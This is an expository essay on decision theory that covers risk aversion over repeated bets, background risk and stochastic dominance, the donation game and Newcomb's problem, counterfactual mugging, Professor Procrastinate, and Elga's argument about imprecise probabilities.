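Some people draw the simpler lesson from Samuelson's theorem that refusing one bet is irrational, because anyone who refuses one must also refuse the package of a hundred, which nobody sane would do. Stefánsson replies that the disputed step in the proof, from preferences given each result of the first 99 bets to a preference about the whole package, is an instance of Event-Wise Dominance. According to this principle, if you can divide the possibilities into events and you prefer the same option given each event, you should prefer that option overall.

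The Allais choices violate Event-Wise Dominance. In each version of the problem, the two options pay the same if the ticket is between 35 and 100. If it is between 1 and 34, the choice between A and B is the same in both versions. Whichever option someone prefers given a ticket from 1 to 34, one of their two Allais choices goes against that preference. So anyone who thinks the Allais choices can be rational must reject Event-Wise Dominance. If we also assume that people can always compare options given an event, the principle implies the Sure-Thing Principle, the part of expected utility theory that the theory's critics mainly dispute.

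A weaker principle, State-Wise Dominance, compares options only in fully specified situations, which include the result of every coin toss. The colleague satisfies it because, in any situation where the hundredth toss is a win, he is better off with the hundredth bet than without it. Stefánsson asks why a division of possibilities that leaves out the result of the last toss should settle the matter when a finer division that includes it does not.

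This is a good reply to anyone who treats Samuelson's theorem as a refutation of moderate risk aversion, but it doesn't answer Thoma. She grants the colleague his preferences and asks why he considers one bet at a time. Stefánsson acknowledges that a complete defence would also have to justify that short-term view, and he does not attempt one.

### Zhao's version for moral decisions

Many people would follow their own attitude to risk with money but feel less free to do so with other people's lives. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, describes an official responding to a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The other would certainly save 400. Choosing the second seems permissible, and expected utility theory alone gives no reason against it, because a risk-averse official's utility function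 can be concave in lives saved.

But officials around the world face many decisions like this one. Over a hundred independent cases, always taking the risky response would save 50,000 people on average, compared with 40,000 for always taking the safe one, and would do worse only about 1.8% of the time. Zhao argues that everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer the risky policy, and that people should act on the policy they prefer. Formally, the pain of losses must grow more slowly than any exponential function, a condition that builds on Ross's work on eventual acceptance.

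That condition works for accepting or refusing a package of bets, but it isn't quite enough for choosing between two policies that both save lives, since neither can produce a loss. If the official's utility from saving x people is 1 − e^(−x/1000), they prefer the safe response however often the case recurs, because certainty equivalents add for exponential utility. Hellwig's condition for ranking large packages by expected value is enough, since it requires risk aversion to fade for large gains as well as large losses. The exception is also rather extreme, since this official would value a hundred risky responses no more highly than saving about 38,000 people for certain.

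Zhao offers two reasons for acting on the preferred policy. The first is resolute choice over a single life. He suggests that someone who sets aside their long-term preferences at every decision is not thinking of themselves as a person who exists over time. The second is a form of rule consequentialism, under which each person follows the rule that would give the best prospect if everyone followed it.

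He concedes that the argument from a single life has exceptions. An official close to retirement may have too few decisions left for the long run to matter, so an older and a younger official should respond differently to the same outbreak. The stakes of one decision may also outweigh those of all the others. The argument also requires the risks to be independent. Zhao notes that it therefore does not extend to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, because whichever theory is true in one decision is true in all of them.

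### Wilkinson on the limits of the long run

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson accepts that a long series of bets pushes risk-averse people towards maximising expected value, but argues that this effect is often too weak. His main example is a choice between a donation that cures one person of blindness for certain and one that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people, or 1.01 people on average.

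If a donor's utility is the square root of the number of people cured, they prefer the risky donation only when they will make the choice more than 2,540 times. With a logarithmic function, the figure is about 5,060. For an REU maximiser with r(p) = p², Wilkinson says 11 repetitions are enough, but this must be a mistake, because 11 risky donations have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone. The formula gives about 320,000, which helps his case, since even someone who made ten such choices a day for 80 years would make only 292,000.

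Some of his exceptions matter less than others. A risk-averse person will prefer a sure cure to an even chance of two cures or none, however often the choice recurs. But both options give one cure on average, so this preference does not reduce the expected total.

Risk attitudes matter much more when stakes are high. For the REU maximiser with r(p) = p², the $90 threshold scales with the size of the bet, so a chance to win $200,000 or lose $100,000 becomes acceptable only if the rest of their position has a standard deviation of about $90,000. Wilkinson gives as examples Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund the contraceptive pill. A lifetime of ordinary choices contains too little uncertainty to dilute decisions on that scale. The theories can therefore agree about everyday choices and still disagree about high-stakes ones, so Thoma's conclusion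 covers only small stakes.

Wilkinson also considers people who are not resolute. Sophisticated choosers often move closer to maximising expected value early in life, because even the cautious options they expect to choose later carry some risk, which adds background uncertainty to the present choice. The three-day example had no such risk, since refusing a bet there left nothing uncertain. Near the end of life, little uncertainty remains, so they become cautious again. Wilkinson compares this with the standard advice to move savings into safer investments before retirement.

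His last defence is that REU theory can still justify refusing a small bet within a long life if the chooser has a more extreme risk function. But a more extreme risk function can justify such refusals only up to a point.

### When background risk settles the matter

Two papers on background risk use first-order stochastic dominance to show when attitudes to risk stop mattering. One prospect dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some. Everyone who prefers more money to less, and who cares only about the probabilities of final amounts, should choose the dominant prospect. That includes expected-utility maximisers and REU maximisers, however risk-averse they are.

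By itself, the lunch bet does not dominate refusing it, because it lowers the chance of ending with at least one's current wealth. This can change if one also has uncertain wealth W, independent of the coin. For any target, a win lifts total wealth to at least the target if W falls short by up to $200, and a loss drops it below the target if W exceeds the target by less than $100. When W is spread so widely that it is about equally likely to land anywhere near the target, the first situation is about twice as likely as the second, so the bet raises the chance of reaching the target.

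The difficulty lies in very low targets. There W is more likely to be just above the target than just below it, and the imbalance must not become too great. If W has a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, the chance of ending below a very low amount is proportional to e^(a/s), where a is the amount and s measures the spread. Losing $100 multiplies that chance by e^(100/s), and winning $200 multiplies it by e^(−200/s). Accepting the bet therefore does not make a very low result more likely if

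½e^(100/s) + ½e^(−200/s) ≤ 1

This holds when s is at least about $208, which means a standard deviation of about $294. Above that level, the bet dominates refusal.

*Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion*, by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, proves the general rule. Let g be the probability density of the background risk, and let S be 1 divided by the largest value of g′/g, the proportional rate at which g rises. For a bet with positive expected value and payoff X, let R be its riskiness, the number that solves E[e^(−X/R)] = 1. The bet dominates refusal whenever R ≤ S. The paper also shows that no weaker condition on S would guarantee this for every such bet.

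The left tail has to be thick. For a normal distribution S is zero, because the density falls at an ever faster proportional rate further into the left tail. A sufficiently cautious person with exponential utility would therefore refuse the lunch bet, however large the standard deviation. The tail need not be thick if losses have a floor, as they do with bankruptcy. With normally distributed wealth averaging $100,000 and a floor at zero, the lunch bet becomes dominant under the paper's formula once the standard deviation reaches about $4,560.

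Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) show in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if one of two gambles has the higher expected value, some independent background risk makes it stochastically dominate the other. They construct this risk for the particular pair of gambles, but once it is large enough, adding further independent noise never undoes the dominance. The background risk can also be almost normally distributed. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, they use a mixture that puts 99% of its weight on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500 and the rest on a distribution with thicker tails.

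Neither result supports taking a bet with negative expected value. Without a floor on losses, no amount of background risk can make such a bet dominant.

The results can be true alongside Gollier and Pratt's finding that many risk-averse people become more cautious when they face an independent background risk with no expected gain, although the two also seem to conflict. For a person of that kind who refuses the bet when their wealth is certain, a background risk with a thick enough tail has an expected utility of minus infinity with or without the bet, so expected utility cannot rank the two options. This problem does not arise for someone who finds their actual finances worrying but not infinitely bad.

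Mu and colleagues compare their thresholds with people's actual wealth. In an earlier study they cite, 71% of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, refused a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Background risk with a standard deviation of about $10,000 would make that bet dominant if the risk follows a logistic distribution, which is like a normal distribution with thicker tails. Mu and colleagues estimate that $1 million in an index fund has that standard deviation over a single day. Evaluating each bet on its own would explain such refusals, but an extreme attitude to risk would not. This weakens Wilkinson's last defence for small bets.

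### Fallbacks

Smaller or thinner-tailed background risks can make people either more or less cautious. An outside option, which a person can fall back on after seeing how a gamble turned out, has a more predictable effect. *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) studies expected-utility maximisers who can swap a bad result for a fallback such as bankruptcy, retraining or disaster relief. If an outcome is worth v and the fallback is worth k, the person receives whichever is larger. The fallback may be uncertain or sometimes unavailable, but it must be independent of the gamble.

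They prove that access to such an option always makes a person less risk-averse. Consider the person with $100 and square-root utility who refused an even chance of winning $96 or losing $75. Suppose a relative promises to top them up to $49 if they ever have less. The toss now leaves them with $196 or $49, an average utility of 10.5, compared with 10 for refusing, so they accept.

Conversely, under mild conditions, any reduction in risk aversion could have come from a fallback, so an observer who sees a person take more risks cannot tell whether that person has become bolder or gained a better fallback. Curello and colleagues also consider every way of replacing each possible outcome with a lottery, which includes adding background risk. Of these changes, only adding a fallback reduces risk aversion for everyone who ranks the outcomes in the same order.

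## Choices divided between people or over time

The arguments about a lifetime of small risks assume that one person chooses every bet and can count on taking the later ones. Often these conditions don't hold. Two people may each control half of a set of bets worth taking together, or one person may have to start a project that a less willing future self must finish.

### The donation game

You and another player each decide whether to make a gift, without seeing the other's choice. For each gift, the giver loses 1 and the other player gains 3. The table shows your result.

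| | The other player gives | The other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | +2 | −1 |
| You keep | +3 | 0 |

Giving always leaves you 1 worse off, so judged alone it is a bet with negative expected value. The same is true for the other player. Yet if you both give, each of you ends up 2 better off than if neither does.

Expected values still add here. To you, your gift is worth −1 and the other player's gift is worth +3, so the pair is worth +2. The drop test removes your gift and keeps theirs, but the other player can apply the same test, and then neither of you gives. If you can both sign a contract to make both gifts or neither, neither player can drop one gift alone, and both should sign.

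Without a contract, the case for giving depends on whether the other player is more likely to give if you do. Let p be the chance that they give if you give, q the chance that they give if you keep, and r = p − q. Then

Giving: 3p − 1

Keeping: 3q

Difference: 3(p − q) − 1 = 3r − 1

So giving has the higher expected value when 3r exceeds 1, or in general when r exceeds the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the other player gives 70% of the time when you give and 30% when you keep, r is 0.4. Giving is then worth 1.1 on average and keeping 0.9. At 60% and 40%, r is 0.2, so giving is worth 0.8 and keeping 1.2.

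### Evidence without influence

Nobody disputes this calculation if your gift influences the other player, for instance because they see it first and like to return favours. People disagree about it when the other player has already decided in another room, and their choice is correlated with yours only because you think alike.

Causal decision theorists compare options by what each would bring about. The other player's decision is already made, so they assign the same probability, s, to the other player giving, whatever you do. Giving is worth 3s − 1 and keeping is worth 3s, so they conclude that you should keep. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each outcome given that you choose the option. If your giving is good evidence that the other player has given, p and q differ, and they conclude that you should give whenever r is above a third.

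*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) illustrates the split with Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Evidential theorists take only the opaque box, while causal theorists take both, because the money is already either there or not. This is the donation game with a cost of 1,000 and a benefit of 1,000,000, so r only has to exceed 0.001, and a predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is accurate enough for that.

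Evidential theorists can point out that people who give do better on average than people who keep, with 1.1 against 0.9 in the first example. Causal theorists reply that givers do better because they tend to meet other givers, and that each of them would have had 1 more by keeping. On this view, the averages compare people in different situations, so they don't help one person choose between two options. The main disagreement is whether a reason to act has to be something that the act would change.

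An altruist who counts both players' gains equally should give in this game whichever theory is right, since any gift costs 1 and produces 3. In other choices the two theories can favour different options even for an altruist, and MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure between them should usually follow the evidential theory. Suppose that option A is better by 10 lives on the causal theory, and B is better by 20 on the evidential theory. Someone who is 75% confident in the causal theory and 25% in the evidential theory weighs 7.5 against 5 and picks A. If nine other people face the same choice and decide as she does, the causal stakes stay at 10, because she causes only her own results, but the evidential stakes rise to 200. She is then weighing 7.5 against 50, so she should pick B.

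The wager assumes that someone can put the two theories' stakes on one scale and then maximise an average across them. A cautious person might object to maximising the average, because adding more correlated choosers makes the bet on the evidential theory larger but no safer. If the theory is false for one of them, it is false for all.

### Wilkinson's argument for risk neutrality

Wilkinson draws a further conclusion from the evidential theory, about moral choices in which someone refuses a bet because of its risk. Suppose the choice is between saving one person from drowning for certain and taking a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves about 1.03 people on average. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number saved prefers the certain rescue, and so does someone who maximises risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p² (Buchak's risk function, not the r of the donation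 game).

Many other people face similar choices, and some of them decide much as you do. If you take the gamble, that is evidence that more of them take it too. Under evidential decision theory, you must take that evidence into account, and on most moral views a life saved far away matters as much as one saved here. So if n of you decide alike, you are in effect choosing between n certain rescues and n independent gambles. By the law of large numbers, the gambles will almost certainly save more people if n is large enough.

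Thoma needed a long life and resolute choice to get a similar result. Here the repetition comes from other people's choices, so the argument applies even to someone with one decision left to make. It also applies to decisions too momentous for the other choices in a single lifetime to dilute, provided that enough other people face stakes of the same size.

The number of repetitions needed depends on the chooser's attitude to risk. Wilkinson suggests that 1,000 would make both the square-root chooser and the chooser with r(p) = p² prefer the gamble. The first needs only about 360, but by the formula the second needs about 16,500. Wilkinson acknowledges that no finite number would persuade some people, such as those with exponential utility in a certain range or a risk function that jumps near certainty.

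Wilkinson therefore rests the full conclusion on an infinite universe. Several leading cosmological theories imply one, and it would contain infinitely many people almost exactly like you in almost exactly your position. Both options then save infinitely many people, which ordinary arithmetic cannot rank. Wilkinson compares them by picking a point in space and time, adding up the difference in value within some distance of it, and letting the distance grow. If the running total eventually becomes positive and stays positive, from every starting point, the first outcome is better. With independent gambles, this happens with probability one for the option with the higher expected value. Every sensible theory of risk prefers a certainty of the better outcome, so risk aversion has nothing left to act on. (When the expected values are equal, the running total keeps crossing zero and neither outcome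 ranks above the other.)

The argument assumes that your choice gives you evidence about other people that your prior inclinations did not. Wilkinson thinks it does, since similar people also respond to their inclinations in similar ways. The argument also assumes that people who tend to do the opposite of what you do are in the minority, which Wilkinson infers from the people one knows. A modest probability that the universe is infinite is enough, unless your utility has an upper limit or you ignore probabilities of that size.

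The weakest assumption is that results become independent with distance. Wilkinson allows nearby results to be correlated, as long as the correlation falls towards zero as the choosers get further apart. That is plausible for roulette wheels, but much less so when the uncertainty is about whether a method works at all. Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each doctor who uses it saves 3 patients, while the old drug saves 1 for certain. Two identical doctors with identical patients depend on the same chemistry however far apart they live. If the drug works for all of them or none, n choices of the new drug save either 3n people or nobody. The average square-root utility is then about 0.87√n, against √n for the old drug, so the square-root chooser sticks with the old drug for every n. Many real moral gambles, such as backing an untested policy, look more like the drug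 than the roulette wheel.

Wilkinson leaves readers to decide how to interpret the result. Someone who finds risk neutrality absurd can treat the result as an objection to evidential decision theory.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the donation game, the two halves of the set belong to different people. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, divides them between two possible futures of one person. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Omega explains all this and tells you the coin landed tails.

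Judged before the toss, the rule "pay if asked" is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = +$4,950

and the rule "refuse" is worth nothing. Judged now, paying is worth −$100. The drop test gives opposite answers at the two times, because the payment's marginal contribution depends on whether heads is still possible.

If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you ever refused Omega, which would make paying $100 the cheaper choice. Causal decision theorists would sign too, because the contract would cause Omega to predict that they will pay. Nesov rules this out by having Omega appear only after the toss. Paying then requires more than resolute choice, because you never adopted a plan to keep to.

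People who would pay argue from the kind of person one should want to be. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines the coin landing heads and Omega explaining that you get nothing because you would have refused. You would then wish you were someone who pays, and the only way to be that person is to pay when asked. Another gives a more ordinary example, in which two lottery tickets remain, one of which wins $10,000, and a friend buys you one for $100 while you are out. It loses, and your friend asks for the $100 back. One reply is that you still owe the money, while another objects that you also have a friendship to protect, which you don't have with Omega.

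People who would refuse say that the coin has landed, the game will not recur, and the $100 buys nothing. Both causal and evidential decision theorists can take this side, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Evidential theorists who give in the donation game refuse here because, once they know the coin landed tails, paying is no longer evidence of good news. Updateless decision theory recommends paying, because its followers act on the rule that looked best before they learned how the coin landed. According to a summary on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such offers in their world. But regular offers also give everyone an ordinary reason to pay, since a reputation for paying earns money on later tosses.

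A symmetrical version makes refusing look worse. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. This is a donation game between your heads self and your tails self, and the same objection applies, since whichever self is asked could save $100 by refusing.

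A rule's advance value also depends on which situations one includes. Several commenters imagine a rival to Omega who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay. If x is the chance of meeting the rival instead of Omega, paying is the better rule only when 4,950(1 − x) > 10,000x, or x is below about 33%. Anyone who defends paying by its advance value therefore has to specify what the person knew beforehand, which Nesov's story does not do.

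### Starting what you may not finish

People can't always rely on their future selves to carry out their plans. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. As Chung (2019) retells it in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, the professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best result is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review, which is the worst result. If he declines, someone less suitable will write it.

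Suppose a good review is worth 10, a mediocre one from somebody else 6, and no review 0. Accepting and writing are complements, like the bridge and the road. Relative to declining, accepting alone loses 6, while accepting and writing gains 4. If f is the chance that he finishes, accepting is worth 10f, so he should accept only if f is above 60%. More generally, the break-even chance is

f = (value of declining − value of failing) / (value of finishing − value of failing)

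If an unfinished job did real damage, worth −90, he would need to be at least 96% sure of finishing.

He may also be able to change f. At 30%, accepting is worth only 3. If he could raise f to 90% by promising a colleague a draft every Friday, accepting would be worth 9 minus the burden of the promise, so he should accept if that burden is below 3.

Philosophers have mostly debated the version in which he could write the review but certainly would not. Actualists hold that he should decline, because accepting would lead to a worse outcome. Possibilists hold that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts available to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith in 1978 published the original example, in which a student's job prospects are at stake.

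The main complaint against possibilism is that following it can produce the worst outcome, however terrible that outcome is. A friend who knows the professor's habits should surely tell him to decline. Possibilists answer that good advice to someone can differ from what that person ought to do. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives that depend on his turning right. We should tell him to turn left, though he ought to turn right. Possibilists can add that the professor ought to accept and write, but that given he won't write, he ought to decline.

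Actualism seems to let people escape duties by being unreliable. It also appears to give the professor two obligations that he cannot meet together, one to decline and one to accept and write. Jackson and Pargetter's reply, which appears in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write, so the reason for declining would disappear. This shows that he could do everything he ought to do, but it doesn't give him a single answer when the invitation arrives. Elsewhere in their paper, in a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) reproduces, they distinguish how to evaluate an option from how to choose the set of options, and say that the choice of set depends on the question one is asking. Asking whether he should accept involves comparing accepting with declining, while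 asking whether he should accept and write brings in a different option.

Smith's later account of ability is more useful to someone deciding whether to start. On this account, you are able now to do something later only if wanting to now would lead you to do it. If a firm decision today would get the review written, the professor can accept and write it, and he should. If no decision today would make a difference, he has to treat his future laziness as a fact about the world and plan around it.

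For bets, some version of the actualist calculation is hard to avoid. The philosopher Christopher Woodard's example, in the same encyclopedia entry, is a nervous flyer who could buy a plane ticket and board but would not board, so buying the ticket would waste the money. Possibilism is a better guide to what the flyer or the professor may later regret, and it is a useful warning against treating a low f as beyond one's control.

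### Managers who refuse what their chief executive wants

Companies divide choices between people as a matter of routine. In Outlook Business' *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly*, the economist Richard Thaler recalls teaching the executives of a publishing company, each of whom ran a magazine or newspaper. He asked whether they would make an investment with a 50% chance of gaining $2 million and a 50% chance of losing $1 million. Three of the 22 said yes. The chief executive, who was in the room, wanted all of them to do it. (Enterprise Garage, retelling the story from Thaler's book *Misbehaving*, gives 23 executives and the same three acceptances.)

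The investment is Samuelson's lunch bet multiplied by 10,000. If the projects are independent, the chief executive faces these prospects.

| Projects undertaken | Expected profit | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | 50% |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $2.6 million | 12.5% |
| 22 | $11 million | $7.0 million | 6.7% |

Together, the 19 refusals cost the company an expected $9.5 million. But the last row understates the risk for a publisher, because a slump in advertising would hurt every title at once. If each pair of projects had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation for all 22 would be about $19 million.

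Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute such refusals to the tendency to treat each decision as unique. A manager who looks at one project sees an even chance of a painful loss and misses how much pooling many projects would reduce the company's risk relative to its expected gain. If the manager wants what is best for the company, this bet-by-bet evaluation is a mistake by the manager's own standards.

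But Thaler also asked one of the executives why he had refused. The executive said that if the project worked, he might get a pat on the back and perhaps a small bonus, but if it failed, he could be fired. This is a different explanation, and it doesn't require him to have made a mistake. Suppose success brings him a bonus of $20,000 and failure brings a one-in-four chance of losing a job worth $200,000 to him. His own expected gain is ½ × $20,000 − ½ × $50,000 = −$15,000, while the company's is +$500,000. He can understand pooling and still refuse, because the company pools 22 projects while he holds only one, and taking on more projects on the same terms would make him worse off.

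To tell the two explanations apart, one can ask the manager whether the company as a whole should make all 22 investments. If he says no, he probably does not understand the effect of pooling. If he says yes but still refuses his own, the problem is his incentives, and explaining the law of large numbers will not help.

Koller, Lovallo and Williams observe that many companies create both problems by considering projects in isolation and holding individuals responsible for results they could not control. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, recall the saying "No one was ever fired for buying an IBM computer", meaning that the expensive choice was the safe one for the buyer. They want companies to reward good bets that turn out badly, such as a $100,000 investment with a 20% chance of returning $1 million, which gains $100,000 on average but usually fails.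 The reward has to depend on the quality of the decision. A manager who earns a bonus for success and suffers nothing for failure would gain from backing any project with some chance of working, including projects that lose money on average.

Divided incentives can also prevent a deal between companies. Rabin and Bazerman describe an insurer that is liable for the first $5 million of a claim, while a reinsurer pays anything above that. The claimant would settle for $5 million, and a trial would cost $6 million on average. The insurer prefers the trial, since it can't lose more than $5 million and might lose less. Settling would save the two companies a combined $1 million on average, but the insurer has no reason to settle unless the reinsurer contributes.

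Even without bad incentives, separate decisions can waste money if they reflect different attitudes to risk. In another of Rabin and Bazerman's examples, an executive turns down a sure profit of $70 million for an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. In the next meeting, the executive rejects an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. Together, these decisions leave the company with an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. Reversing both would have given it an even chance of $64 million or $80 million. The same thing can happen when a sales department that likes risk makes one choice, a legal department that hates it makes the other, and nobody sees both.

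Kahneman and Lovallo argue that treating a project as unique also makes people neglect how similar projects have turned out, so their forecasts are too optimistic. Optimism encourages managers to take risks while timidity discourages them, so a chief executive who corrects only the timidity could lose money. Thaler's investment breaks even at a one-third chance of success. If the managers' projects succeed 30% of the time, not the 50% they forecast, each one loses $100,000 on average, and a chief executive who persuades all 22 managers to go ahead should expect to lose $2.2 million.

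## Bets whose probabilities are unclear

The publisher's managers had a forecast, even if it was too high. Sometimes the evidence supports no particular probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why anyone should put the probability that the next object will be toothpaste at 54% instead of 18% or 91%.

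Many philosophers think that when a probability is unclear, a reasonable person's degree of belief is a range, such as 10% to 80%. Someone with a range can't always tell whether a bet makes or loses money on average, and may refuse it for that reason alone. To set aside attitudes to risk, we assume throughout that each extra dollar is worth the same to the chooser.

### Two rules for choosing with a range

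The usual model of an unsharp probability is a set of probability assignments. Each assignment gives every event a single number and obeys the ordinary laws of probability. The range for an event covers the numbers that the assignments give it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, a range of probabilities alone leaves out information. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Bradley (2018) gives the example of someone who knows nothing about an event. Their range is 0% to 100% for both the event and its opposite, but every probability assignment in their set that gives the event 90% gives its opposite 10%. This matters for sets of bets, because two bets can each look bad under some assignment in the set without both looking bad under the same one.

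A bet has an expected value under each probability distribution in the set. Under the worst-case rule, maximin, the chooser takes the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Maximality, a more permissive rule, allows any option unless a single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution.

Suppose a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if an event with a 30% to 70% chance happens. Someone using the worst-case rule refuses it, because it would lose 0.15 on average if the chance is 30%. Under maximality, they may buy it or refuse it.

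### Elga's two bets

Suppose your probability for H, the claim that it will rain tomorrow, ranges from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers you two bets.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

If the probability of H is p, A gains 15 − 25p on average and B gains 25p − 10.

| Option | Expected gain at p = 10% | At p = 50% | At p = 80% | Worst case |
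|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | +12.5 | +2.5 | −5 | −5 |
| B only | −7.5 | +2.5 | +10 | −7.5 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

If you are offered only one of the bets, you refuse it under the worst-case rule and may refuse it under maximality. If you take both, one wins $15 and the other loses $10, so you are certain to gain $5, much like with the pair of prediction-market tickets.

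The expected values still add here, and p cancels out of the sum. A is favourable when p is below 60% and B when p is above 40%, so at least one of them has positive expected value whatever p is, as it must for the total to be positive. But your range for p is too wide for you to tell which one.

If the bookmaker offered all four options at once, neither rule would cause trouble. Under the worst-case rule you would take both bets. Under maximality you could take A, B or both, but you could not decline both, because taking both is worth $5 more than declining both under every probability in the set.

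Elga has the bookmaker offer the bets one after the other. You know in advance that B will follow A, and your opinion about the rain does not change in between. His main premise is that a perfectly rational person accepts at least one of the bets. They need not accept both, since someone who thinks rain very likely does better with B alone. Anyone with a sharp probability and linear value for money will always accept at least one. Elga argues that no acceptable rule guarantees that people with unsharp probabilities will do so, and concludes that perfectly rational people have sharp ones. Two rational people may still hold different sharp probabilities on the same evidence.

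### Elga's objections to the rules

Applied to one bet at a time, maximality permits you to refuse A and then B. Elga finds this plainly irrational, though he admits he has no further argument for that view. Some theorists accept the result. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2, and replied, "I am sure that cowards may be rational." Isaac Levi held that nobody has to use the same probability for both decisions.

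One strict rule, the midpoint rule, avoids the problem by replacing the range with its midpoint. A person with a range of 10% to 80% then bets as if the probability were 45%, and so accepts both A and B. For them, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would also be worth exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too thin to fix a probability of 45% is also too thin to fix a price of $45.

Sarah Moss pointed out another fault in the midpoint rule, which Elga acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). People who follow the rule do not always bet like people with sharp probabilities. Suppose that one of three horses must win, and that the set has three members, each giving a different horse 60% and the other two 20% each. Every horse has a range of 20% to 60%, with a midpoint of 40%. Someone who follows the rule and judges one ticket at a time would pay $40 for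 a $100 ticket on each horse, and lose $20 for certain.

Elga then considers three rules that link one choice to another. Under NARROW, a choice narrows your range to the probabilities at which that choice was right. Refusing A leaves you with a range of 60% to 80%. B then gains at least $5 on average, so you accept it. Elga objects that beliefs should not change without new evidence. Someone unsure about the rain might reasonably put on either a poncho or a suede jacket, but under NARROW, choosing the poncho would make them confident of rain.

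Under PLAN, your beliefs stay the same, but when you refuse A you form a plan to accept B, and you then carry it out. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she is offered B after refusing A, and in another she is only ever offered B. Her beliefs about rain and the money at stake are the same in both, so Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to take B in the first and leave her free to refuse it in the second. Sally does not mind breaking plans, and Elga finds a bare rule against doing so no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

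Under SEQUENCE, each refusal is rational, but refusing both bets is not. Sally's case also counts against SEQUENCE, because refusing B would complete an irrational pair of refusals in one situation but not in the other.

Defenders of resolute choice deny that an earlier plan is irrelevant in this way. But Elga seems right that once Sally has refused A, she can no longer get the certain $5 and faces an ordinary decision about B. If she made a mistake, it was refusing A.

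### Looking ahead before refusing A

Several philosophers have replied that a person deciding about A should work out what they will do about B. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) sets out the calculation for the worst-case rule.

| Worst-case expected gain | Accept B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | +5 | −5 |
| After refusing A | −7.5 | 0 |

A person will accept B if they have accepted A and refuse it otherwise. Accepting A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the person accepts A. B lowers the worst case by 7.5 for someone who holds nothing, but raises it by 10 for someone who holds A, because B does well under the probabilities that make A look bad.

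Elga's 2010 paper claimed that a worst-case chooser could refuse both bets. He withdrew this in the errata, but noted that worst-case choosers will sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $20 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and the coin is independent of the rain. The bet gains $5 on average whatever the chance of rain. Someone who already knows how the coin landed and whether it will rain offers to tell you whether the two match (heads and rain, or tails and no rain). If they match, your chance of heads becomes your chance of rain, 10% to 80%, and the bet's worst case falls to −$7. If they don't, it becomes your chance of no rain, 20% to 90%, and the worst case is −$4. As a worst-case chooser, you would refuse the bet either way, so you should pay up to $5 not to be told.

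In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that a worst-case chooser never refuses both bets, whatever their range of probabilities, if they know their own beliefs, expect those beliefs to stay the same, are certain they will choose rationally later and remember what they did. Chandler also observes that Elga's premise does not follow from the familiar rule against choosing an option that is worse whatever happens, because nobody in the sequence chooses directly between taking both bets and taking neither.

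Maximality still lets people refuse both under these conditions. So does E-admissibility, a stricter rule that allows an option only if it is best under at least one member of the set. Suppose that one member makes H certain and another makes it impossible, and that you think yourself equally likely to accept or refuse B later. If H is certain, refusing A gains 7.5 on average and accepting it loses 2.5, so you may refuse A, and you may then refuse B. (Chandler's own calculation uses the member that makes H impossible, under which refusing A does worse, but the conclusion stands.)

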